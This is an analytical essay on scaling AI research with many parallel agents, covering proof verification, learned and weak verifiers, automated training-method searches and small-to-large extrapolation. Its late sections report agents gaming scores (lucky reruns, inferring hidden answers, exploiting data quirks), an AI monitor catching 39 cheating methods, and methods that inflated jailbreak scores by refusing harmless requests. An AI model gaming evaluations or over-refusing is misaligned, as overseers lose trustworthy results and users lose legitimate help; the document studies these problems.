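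OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of the release. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the manuscripts, but they include only the errors found in the first day, so the true error rate could be much higher. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified.

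Unformalised proofs are hard to judge, even in good faith. In February 2026, OpenAI tried the ten research problems of First Proof, a challenge set by leading mathematicians. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish on such problems without expert review. It first claimed six solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

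Lean checks the steps of a formal proof, but someone who knows the field still has to check that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript. Mismatches are easy to miss. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning. If a statement's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean will accept the proof. Another AI model can look for such mistakes, but it then becomes part of the verifier and adds its own errors.

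The amount of human work that remains depends on how many theorems the search covers. If a laboratory wants a proof of one theorem, a mathematician checks the formal statement once, and Lean can then check a million attempts. The October release covered hundreds of theorems, so it needs hundreds of these human checks, each by somebody who knows the subject. Formal proof therefore reduces human checking much more when a search makes many attempts at one problem than when it makes one attempt at each of many problems.

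Writing the formal proof takes work too. OpenAI said that its model took 88 hours to develop a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*). That added about a fifth to the time, but verification can add far more. Formalising an 18-page solution to an Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean. Many useful claims, such as the claim that a new training method works well on real data, can't be proved at all.

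### Learned scorers and combinations of weak verifiers

When no program can decide whether a candidate is correct, a laboratory can train a reward model on examples that a slow, trusted test or human reviewers have already evaluated. The model scores a new candidate in seconds, but a large search tends to find candidates that the model scores too highly.

Several unreliable scorers together may do better than one. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined 33 reward models and language-model judges to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so a plain average gave too much influence to the bad ones. Weighting the verifiers using the answer key raised the success rate by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. But a searcher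 with a complete answer key doesn't need verifiers, and with labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy dropped by 20.1% on average.

Their method, Weaver, uses a similarly small set of labels to estimate the share of correct answers, and infers each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. In a simplified case, suppose three verifiers, A, B and C, make independent mistakes, are each right more than half the time, and err equally often on right and wrong answers. If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the only accuracies that fit are 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C, which can be calculated without labeling any answers.

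With Weaver choosing the answers, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7% on several reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini (86.7%), a model trained specifically to reason. Weaver did 13.5% better than majority voting. Running 33 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computing, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a small model with 400 million parameters to reproduce the combined scores. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computing for verification. The laboratory again does the work in advance, running the full set of verifiers only to create training data for the small model.

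The method can fail when verifiers don't make their mistakes independently. Suppose A is right 90% of the time, while B and C are two copies of one model that is right 70% of the time. B and C always agree, and each agrees with A on 66% of answers. The same calculation then gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and A only 66%. Real verifiers are rarely exact copies, but Iyengar's eight judges often accepted the same wrong answers. Weaver's results suggest that shared mistakes were not bad enough to ruin the method on these benchmarks. A laboratory would still need some reliable labels to check whether this holds for its own problem.

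### Spending more computing on each check

A laboratory can also keep its existing verifier and use more computation to check each solution. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and then check every solution 50 times. In each check, the model rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. If the leading solutions scored within 5% of one another and gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs.

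| Benchmark | One attempt | Most common of 200 answers | Best-scoring of 200 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one problem from AIME, a competition for strong school students, only one of the 200 solutions had the right answer, while 124 shared the same wrong one. The checks gave the right solution a score of 98% and scored each of those 124 at 36% or lower. So a verifier can find a right answer that voting would miss.

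Zhao and colleagues also found that the model chose a right solution more often as the pool of solutions grew, even though a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that might look convincing. They looked only at problems for which at least one solution was right, and kept the number of checks per solution at 50. They attribute the improvement to larger pools being more likely to contain a right solution that is also carefully argued, which is easier to recognise. The pools went up to only 200 solutions, so the trend may reverse in much larger ones, where very convincing wrong solutions also become more likely.

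Each of these checks used 13,000 tokens (pieces of text), so the 10,000 checks for one problem used 130 million tokens and cost about $650 at the prices of the time. Writing the 200 solutions would have cost at most about $8. For the 15 AIME problems, the checks would cost roughly $9,750 in total, and they gave four more right answers than voting did. Dropping poor solutions after ten checks reduced the cost to about $200 per problem, and using a smaller model for the checks reduced it to $12. With the smaller model, the search still solved 7 of the 15 AIME problems.

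Models verified much worse without this effort. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult cases left over from their searches and asked other models whether each solution was right. GPT-4o recognised 31% of the wrong solutions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.5%, while random guessing would have caught 20%. When GPT-4o saw a right and a wrong solution side by side, it picked the right one 43% of the time, worse than chance. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length, caught 69% of the wrong solutions and picked correctly 84.5% of the time. All these models date from 2024, and o1-preview's lead over the other two suggests that later reasoning models verify considerably better.

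### Are language models better referees than authors?

Cunningham suggests that language models make it easier to write a polished paper, so polish is a less useful sign of quality, but that they also make it easier to check what the paper claims. He expects people to attach machine-verified checklists to their documents, showing, for example, whether the factual claims are accurate and the argument is consistent. If he is right, thousands of AI researchers could check one another's work instead of waiting for human reviewers.

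He predicts this but does not test it. The results of Zhao and colleagues partly support the prediction, because Gemini could recognise solutions it could rarely write. But Zhao and colleagues also describe a "remarkable mismatch" between how well leading models solved problems and how poorly they verified solutions when simply asked.

One objection is that a judge may share the errors of the model it checks. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024) that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Two better models get right every question the judge does and some that it misses, for true scores of 90% and 95%. The 90% model makes half of the judge's mistakes, so it agrees with the judge on 90% of the questions. The 95% model makes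 only a quarter of them and agrees on 85%, so the judge ranks it lower. In a search, such a judge would score an answer that repeats its own mistake above a correct one.

A judge that compares answers may detect an error by reading the reasoning, much as a referee can follow a proof that he could not have found. But high agreement with experts does not establish that a judge ranks candidates well. Dorner and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a judge that agrees with the truth 99% of the time can misrank two models whose true scores differ by less than 2 percentage points.

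The other objection is that measuring how good the judge is takes reliable labels. A laboratory can use a small set of true labels to correct the average of many judge verdicts. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, this can at most halve the number of true labels needed. If measuring a model's accuracy would take 1,000 expert labels without such a judge, it will still take at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the judge provides. In their experiments, larger reductions appeared only when the best models of the time judged much weaker ones.

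That limit applies to measuring a model's average accuracy, not to picking one good candidate. It also wouldn't apply if the judge's verdicts were more accurate than the author's answers, as Cunningham expects. But a laboratory can't assume its judge is that accurate, and testing this also requires labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) recommends building a judge's error rates into the estimate instead of treating its verdicts as the truth. In the simplest version, if a judge accepts a share q of all candidates, the share that is correct is (q − f)/(s − f), where s is the share of correct candidates it accepts and f is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. If q is 12%, s is 90% and f is 10%, then 2.5% of the candidates are correct. If f is 11% instead, only 1.3% are. So when correct candidates are rare, a small error in f can halve the estimate. The correction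 also estimates only how many candidates are correct, so the searcher still has to find out which ones.

Good labels are often scarce. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 cases. Human experts scored 15 of them, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so most of the measured agreement was between one model and another, as the paper acknowledges. Even if a judge matched the experts on all 15 cases, its true error rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level.

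Cunningham limits his argument to what he calls internal properties, which a reader can judge from the work alone. For example, a model can check whether a tax return follows the rules or whether a paper's conclusions follow from its data. Whether a new training method improves a large model is an external property. A good referee can predict the answer and perhaps filter out the worst ideas, but finding out requires training the model or using a smaller training run as a proxy.

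## AI research tasks with an automatic score

On some AI research tasks, a program can score every attempt, for example by measuring how well a small model predicts text after five minutes of training. AI agents can work on such tasks for days without waiting for a person to judge the results. Their results on these tasks are therefore the best evidence so far of what large numbers of AI agents could achieve in research, though people chose the tasks partly because they are easy to score.

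### AlphaEvolve and its evaluators

AlphaEvolve, the Google system that Wei describes as guess-and-check, keeps a population of programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator scores each new version. The user typically provides the evaluator. Several processors can produce new versions at once.

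*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents for science, lists AlphaEvolve's engineering uses: scheduling work in data centres, speeding up matrix multiplication, designing circuits and improving the code compilers produce. These problems suit a large search. An evaluator can check a new matrix multiplication program, for instance, by running it, timing it and comparing its output with the old program's. This takes little computing and measures the speed the engineers want.

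Writing a good evaluator can take a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve in mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Like the $50,000 test suite in the earlier example, this work is worthwhile only if many attempts follow.

METR (2026) classes AlphaEvolve's speed-ups as anecdotal evidence. A list of successes doesn't show how often the system failed. METR sees more value in public contests with a record of progress over time, because they make it possible to compare agents and people on the same task.

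### Karpathy's five-minute training runs

Karpathy published a simple version of his research setup as *autoresearch* (2026). An agent edits one file, which contains the model and its training procedure. It trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise discards it. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. One GPU can run about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. VentureBeat reports that 126 experiments in one overnight run lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697, or about 3%.

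The fixed time limit makes it fair to compare very different changes, but only if they run on the same type of chip. SkyPilot's 16 GPUs were a mix of H100s and faster H200s. In a discussion thread started by hopechong (2026), *Scaling Karpathy's Autoresearch*, one commenter reports that the agent found scores were better on the H200s. It then screened ideas on the H100s and retested the best ones on the H200s. Otherwise, a mediocre idea run on an H200 could have outscored a better one run on an H100.

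The 16 GPUs also ran fewer experiments each than a single GPU did. SkyPilot reports about 90 experiments an hour, or between five and six per GPU, compared with about ten for an agent with a single GPU. Of about 910 experiments submitted in eight hours, about 700 gave valid results.

Karpathy himself used a private version of autoresearch to search through 700 changes on a 12-layer model. He then applied the improvements to a 24-layer model in nanochat, his project for training small language models. The nanochat contest measures how long eight H100 GPUs take to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE, a combined score from 22 tests. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, which Karpathy maintains, the agent's changes cut this time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

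The small model made the search affordable. nanochat's documentation prices a GPU at about $3 an hour, so five minutes on one GPU costs 25 cents and a full two-hour run on eight costs about $48. Testing all 700 changes at full size would have cost about $34,000 and taken 59 days on one eight-GPU machine. The same machine costs about $1,150 for the two days the actual search took.

Karpathy trained the improved 24-layer model five times, and its average CORE score was 0.2690, above GPT-2's 0.2565. He needed several runs because scores vary even when the training setup is identical. Before the agent's changes, seven identical runs had scored between 0.251 and 0.268, and three of them had fallen short of GPT-2. The public version of autoresearch doesn't optimise CORE, so CORE was a fairly independent test. The new model's prediction score was only slightly better than the old one's (0.71808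 against 0.71854), so Karpathy did not shorten the training further.

Kahn reports that some critics saw the project as a rediscovery of AutoML, a family of older methods for automatically finding good model designs and settings. Another commenter in the thread argued that a standard statistical search would have found most of the changes faster, since they only adjusted numerical settings. But Karpathy had written earlier in the thread that a second round of autoresearch, which cut the time from 1.80 to 1.65 hours, also added new components to the model. He had told the agent to look for ideas in another fast-training project, so he and that project's contributors deserve part of the credit.

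A person also found a larger improvement than either round of automated search. Switching the training dataset cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, or 27%, after Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success. An agent running the public version of autoresearch could not have found this, because the rules don't let it change the data.

A much larger search on a similar task produced a smaller improvement. In May 2026, the AI company Prime Intellect reported that two agents had made about 10,000 runs to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small GPT model. The record fell by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The runs took about 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs, which would cost $42,000 at $3 an hour.

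Small gains like this are also hard to confirm. In a later test, Prime Intellect started its agents from a training method that the public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps. Under the company's own verification rules, the method needed 3,290. The 40-step difference is two thirds the size of the improvement from those 10,000 runs.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a larger experiment at Anthropic. AI agents searched for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The task imitates a future problem in AI safety, in which people will have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

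The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would with correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a score of 0.23 means the strong model is right 64.6% of the time, and a score of 0.97 means it is right 79.4% of the time.

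The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, including computing.

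The comparison favours the agents in two ways. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked for scoring, so the test data guided their search, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. Because of the winner's curse, 0.97 is probably too high.

Results on other tasks were mixed. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to judging mathematical answers and code, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both tasks, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried a method that had originally scored 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they hadn't found a good way to get the model's own opinion about each pair of answers, so the method might still work with more effort.

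In earlier development runs, agents did better when they could plan their own experiments than when they had to follow fixed steps. They often tested an idea's main assumption quickly and ran full training only if the assumption held. They could also learn more from a failure than a search that uses only the score. If training fails because one setting is too high, an evolutionary search may abandon the whole approach, while an agent can read the training log, correct the setting and try again. Wen and colleagues did not confirm these observations at full scale.

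They suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. But dividing these 800 hours of work among 1,000 agents would give each one 48 minutes, and a single training run can take almost two hours. The agents also read one another's findings while they worked, and a thousand agents starting at once would have nothing to read until the first runs finished.

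### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) applied a similar approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed could train a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents tested roughly 150 methods per behaviour.

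Chen and colleagues measured each behaviour with three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They then took the geometric mean of these results, so a method has to improve the model on every benchmark to score above zero. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives a score of 20%, while closing 80% of one and none of the other gives zero.

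An automatic check also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell with the winning methods in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but drops in all ten cases are very unlikely to be due to chance. The agents probably achieved some of their gains by making the models worse at following instructions, which the check was too imprecise to detect.

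In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, which the agents had not optimised. Chen and colleagues chose methods for further tests by picking, from the leading ones, whichever did best on that benchmark. These methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case when another AI model tried to provoke it in simulated conversations.

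In a final experiment with a much more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% on simulated conversations covering all ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is more encouraging than the 0.5-point gain in the earlier study, but the same kind of conversations had guided the search, and the early version had already received some training of this sort.

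### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of them, no human idea both improved the score and passed the check on general abilities.

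Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, and researchers at leading AI companies might have had stronger ideas. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how good the agents' first ideas were. It does show how useful it is to have a check that is easy to run, since the agents could try 150 methods and learn from each result.

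A whole search by agents would cost roughly as much as one idea from a person paid for the full eight hours, leaving out the cost of scoring and monitoring the methods. Chen and colleagues paid researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 per idea, while an agent cost about $4 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, and training 150 methods at $3 per GPU-hour would add about $225, for a total of about $1,185.

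### Optimising a single benchmark

The methods generalised much less well when the agents optimised only one benchmark. In one experiment, the agents tried to make a model resist prompt injection, which hides instructions in the text a model processes. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark that guided the search. It closed 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on a third.

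Chen and colleagues then ran three teams of eight agents on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. All three teams improved on their own benchmark, but on tests they had not optimised for, the winning methods barely changed the scores on average. Many methods also raised the benchmark score by making the model refuse harmless requests. On two of the benchmarks, methods rejected for this reason closed 80% and 95% of the gap on average, while the accepted ones closed 29% and 43%. An agent that saw only the benchmark score would have chosen a model that refused almost everything.

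Even with several benchmarks, the later improvements in a search may add little. Chen and colleagues separately tested methods from different parts of the ranking in simulated conversations. For prompt injection, scored from 1 (safe) to 10, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method from the middle of the ranking 2.5, and the winner 2.1. For deception, the middle method did about as well as the winner. If this pattern is general, a laboratory could stop such a search much earlier. But they tested only four methods for each behaviour, too few to tell whether the gains had stopped.

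### Do agents need different starting ideas?

A thousand copies of one agent may all try the same thing. To test this, Wen and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different, loosely described research direction and compared them with nine agents given none. The agents with different directions improved faster and reached a higher final score. The others soon concentrated on a few approaches, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. The experiment compared only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the difference.

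The agents did much worse with more detailed guidance, a large pool of specific ideas that Claude wrote in advance. Many of the ideas again involved self-training, and many others sounded sensible but failed. Agents that had committed to these ideas wasted compute they could have redirected after the first bad results.

Chen and colleagues found that teams of agents did about equally well on jailbreaks whether they started with no human idea, one shared idea, or a different idea for each of the five agents. They ran each setup seven times. The teams with five different ideas started out more varied, but this difference disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent. By the second half of the search, nearly all the methods in every team belonged to the same family.

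The agents probably converged because they could read one another's results and abandon their starting ideas. The experiment can't show whether they found the best approach or wasted effort because a better one never got a fair trial. In two further runs, an AI judge rejected every proposal it considered too predictable. The agents scored as well as before or better, but in simulated conversations the resulting model was much less power-seeking and more sycophantic.

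### How agents gamed the scores

Wen and colleagues hid the correct labels and worked hard to make their tests difficult to game. The agents still raised their scores without solving the problem, by exploiting accidental patterns in the data, keeping the luckiest of many repeated runs, working out some hidden answers from the scores they received, and finding answers without using the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted this. The mathematics and coding data were so easy to game that the main search used only the chatbot data.

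Limiting the number of scored submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions for hundreds of hours of work. Such a limit would also remove most of the feedback that makes this kind of search possible. Wen and colleagues instead recommend testing the final methods on entirely new datasets.

Chen and colleagues took more precautions from the start. A separate program scored the models, and an AI monitor read the code of every method before training. AI models later reviewed all 1,601 methods and found cheating in 39 (2.4%), though they may have missed some cases. In 26 of the 39, the agent had simply rerun the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents that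 tried harder might succeed.

### Success rates and the price of an attempt

An automatic score does not guarantee that a search will succeed. *ResearchGym* tests agents only on AI research problems that programs can score. An agent beat the human-written baseline in 1 of 15 evaluations. Because there were so few evaluations, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from 0.2% to 32%.

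ResearchGym's success rate of 1 in 15 can be enough for a parallel search. Karpathy's agent kept only 20 of 700 changes, about 1 in 35, and still made training 11% faster, because each failure took only a few minutes and the successes added up. A ResearchGym evaluation covers a much longer project. Ten attempts at a project would give about a 50% chance of at least one success if all the projects were equally hard, but a much lower chance on most of them if the single success came from an unusually easy one.

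The table compares the successful searches. The costs for autoresearch and for Chen and colleagues are the rough estimates given above.

| Search | Training time per attempt | Size and cost of search | Result on other models or tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| autoresearch on nanochat | about 5 minutes | 700 changes, about $1,150 | larger model trained 11% faster |
| Wen and colleagues | under 2 hours | 800 agent-hours, $18,000 | mixed on new datasets, no clear gain in production |
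| Chen and colleagues | about 30 minutes | about 150 methods per behaviour, $1,200 | gains on held-out tests for all ten behaviours |

All three searches used small models, which kept each attempt short and inexpensive. The agents in ResearchGym were older than those in the August study, so better models may explain part of the difference in results. But even the newer agents needed benchmarks that people had already built and validated. Chen and colleagues point out that some harmful behaviours may appear only after an agent has worked for days. In a search for ways to prevent those behaviours, every check would need a much longer run.

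## Whether small experiments predict large training runs

Many ideas in AI research are meant to improve very large models, and the only complete check on such an idea is a full training run. A laboratory can seldom afford to repeat that run, let alone repeat it for each of a thousand ideas. A large parallel search therefore has to test its ideas on small models and assume that the best ones will also work best at full size. The automated searches had mixed results. Karpathy's changes carried over from a 12-layer model to a 24-layer one, but the method that Wen and colleagues tried in production gave no clear gain. If ideas rank differently on large models, adding researchers only speeds up the search for ideas that work best on small ones.

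### Ladders, fitted curves and transferred settings

The simplest approach is to train one small model per idea and pick the winner, which assumes that the order stays the same at every size. A *scaling ladder* drops that assumption. The laboratory trains models of several increasing sizes for each idea, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the full size. A common curve is

L = E + A/C^α,

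where L is the loss (how badly the model predicts text), C is the compute used in training, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and A and α are constants fitted to the data.

Suppose one idea is tested in three runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, and the losses are 2.0, 1.6 and 1.28 above the irreducible loss E. This excess shrinks by a fifth each time, so the curve predicts 0.82 for a run with a hundred times the compute of the largest. A second idea gives 2.4, 1.8 and 1.35. Its excess is higher at all three sizes but shrinks by a quarter each time, so its predicted excess at full size is 0.76, lower than the first idea's. Comparing the ideas at only one of the three smaller sizes would have led to the wrong choice.

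The best training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, normally shift as a model grows. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced μTransfer, which rescales parts of the model and its training so that near-optimal settings stay about the same as the model grows. Engineers can then tune a small model and use its settings on the large one.

Extrapolation from small runs has sometimes succeeded. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a laboratory that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousand times less compute. But it points out that small runs alone cannot establish that their results extend to larger ones, so somebody has to train larger models to check. Predicting one model's performance also doesn't show that the laboratory chose the right idea, because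 nobody trained the rejected alternatives at that size.

### How often small runs pick the better dataset

For *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, covering every combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starting points. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that produced the better small model also produced the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

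Tests on models with 150 million parameters identified the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, using roughly 2% of the large models' compute. Some of the wrong choices were probably between datasets that performed almost equally well, since repeated runs of the same large model could differ by about 2 percentage points. When *Predictable Scaling* (2026) measures how well rankings carry over, it excludes pairs of ideas that differ by less than the noise, because their order is arbitrary.

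Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting curves across several model sizes, and none predicted the better dataset more accurately than a test at a single size with the same compute. A fitted curve can show that one dataset will overtake another as models grow, but fitting it means estimating a slope from a few noisy points, and for most pairs of datasets the extra error seems to have cancelled the advantage.

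The choice of benchmark mattered more. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with 100,000 times less compute than the large models used, but the ranking on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost unpredictable. On two programming benchmarks, the small models solved so few problems that their scores were useless for ranking, which is an example of the sparse signal described earlier. When Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability a model gave to the correct program, the accuracy of the predicted rankings rose to about 80%. The same change did not help small models predict large models' accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks.

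These models are small by current standards, but measuring the 80% figure took about 820,000 hours on H100 GPUs, or about $2.5 million at $3 an hour. A similar study with the largest models would be too expensive for any laboratory.

### Tuning can change the winner

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues object to this in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025). Companies tune a large model's settings to the dataset they have chosen, they argue, so a fair test should compare datasets using the best settings for each. In one of their experiments, a 125-million-parameter model did better on a well-known web dataset than on a version with more duplicates removed, but a slightly higher learning rate reversed the order.

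Across 23 datasets, the ranking from small models with standard learning rates had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from larger, individually tuned models. Picking only the top few datasets from the small runs could leave the large model's loss more than 0.25 higher than with the best dataset. In the ladder example, the next tenfold increase in compute would lower the loss by about that much.

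Wang and colleagues propose training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This made the small models worse but raised the correlation between their results and those of the large models above 0.92. At such low rates, a model's result depends mostly on how closely its training data matches the test data, so the ranking of datasets changes little with model size. At higher rates, other effects that depend on the training settings can reverse the ranking. The largest models they tested had only about a billion parameters, and each was trained on its data only once.

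Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones, and that clear scaling curves appear only after extensive tuning. With careful tuning, they used small models to work out where to put the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The field had taken years to settle that question. So small experiments can give the right answer, but one short run per idea may not be enough.

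### Rankings that reverse with size

Tuning and repeated runs don't help if the best choice really changes with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how many times a model should reread a limited set of Wikipedia text. At 35 million parameters, 36 repetitions gave a lower loss than 24, but at 80 million, the loss was 0.139 lower with 24 repetitions than with 36. Measuring the smaller model more precisely would have made the researchers more confident in a choice that was wrong for the larger one.

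Filtering web text can produce a similar reversal. For models that learn from images and captions, *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that keeping only the top 10% to 20% of the data worked best in short training runs, and that looser filters worked better in longer ones. Strict filtering leaves less data, so a long run has to repeat it more often.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared training on an unfiltered pool of 670 million tokens with training on what each of five filters kept, which ranged from 2% to 50% of the pool. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered pool showed no sign of catching up with those trained on four of the five filtered versions. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered pool did better than those trained on any filtered version after enough training.

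Mohri and colleagues could find this reversal with fairly small models because they shrank the data along with the models. A small run that draws fresh text from an enormous dataset never repeats any, so filtering would probably still give better results. They extrapolate from small experiments to predict that, with a pool of 240 trillion tokens, training on unfiltered data could beat using one standard filter at about 10^30 operations of training compute. That is around 10,000 times the compute of the largest current runs, so filtering may remain the right choice for years.

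### Improvements that grow with scale

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) helped establish the usual estimate that better training methods cut the compute needed to reach a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible by removing well-known improvements from a small modern language model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

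They then compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, the leading design before it. At a loss that small models reach easily, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. At a lower loss, which took the LSTM roughly a hundred times more compute to reach, it needed 29 times as much as the Transformer. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives a factor of 77. The Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

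The other change that grew with scale corrected a mistaken extrapolation. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI concluded from fairly small models that a laboratory with more compute should spend most of the increase on a larger model. Under their rule, a hundred times more compute means about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and data should grow about equally, which means about tenfold each for the same increase in compute. The two rules give similar results at the sizes used in the first study but diverge at larger ones.

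| Change | Estimated saving in compute at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total, measured on a logarithmic scale because savings multiply. In the earlier estimate, the Transformer accounted for only about 20% of the progress, partly because its advantage was modeled as a fixed factor of about seven.

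The exact figures are very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of up to 29 million parameters and extrapolated the curves to about 10^22 operations, roughly a million times the compute where their fits begin. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% puts the total between 485 and 35,860, although the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of it. Better tuning of the LSTM could also narrow the gap. The study covers developments only through 2023, leaves out reinforcement learning, and did not test changes in data.

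Better data may account for much of the progress in pretraining. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who notes that automated researchers could find many such data improvements simply by testing them. But Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less for larger models, as Mohri and colleagues found for filtering.

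### What a search on small models would miss

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that an important idea can look only modestly useful in small experiments, and that some ideas may even hurt small models but help large ones. If so, a thousand AI researchers who can experiment only on small models could discard their most valuable ideas.

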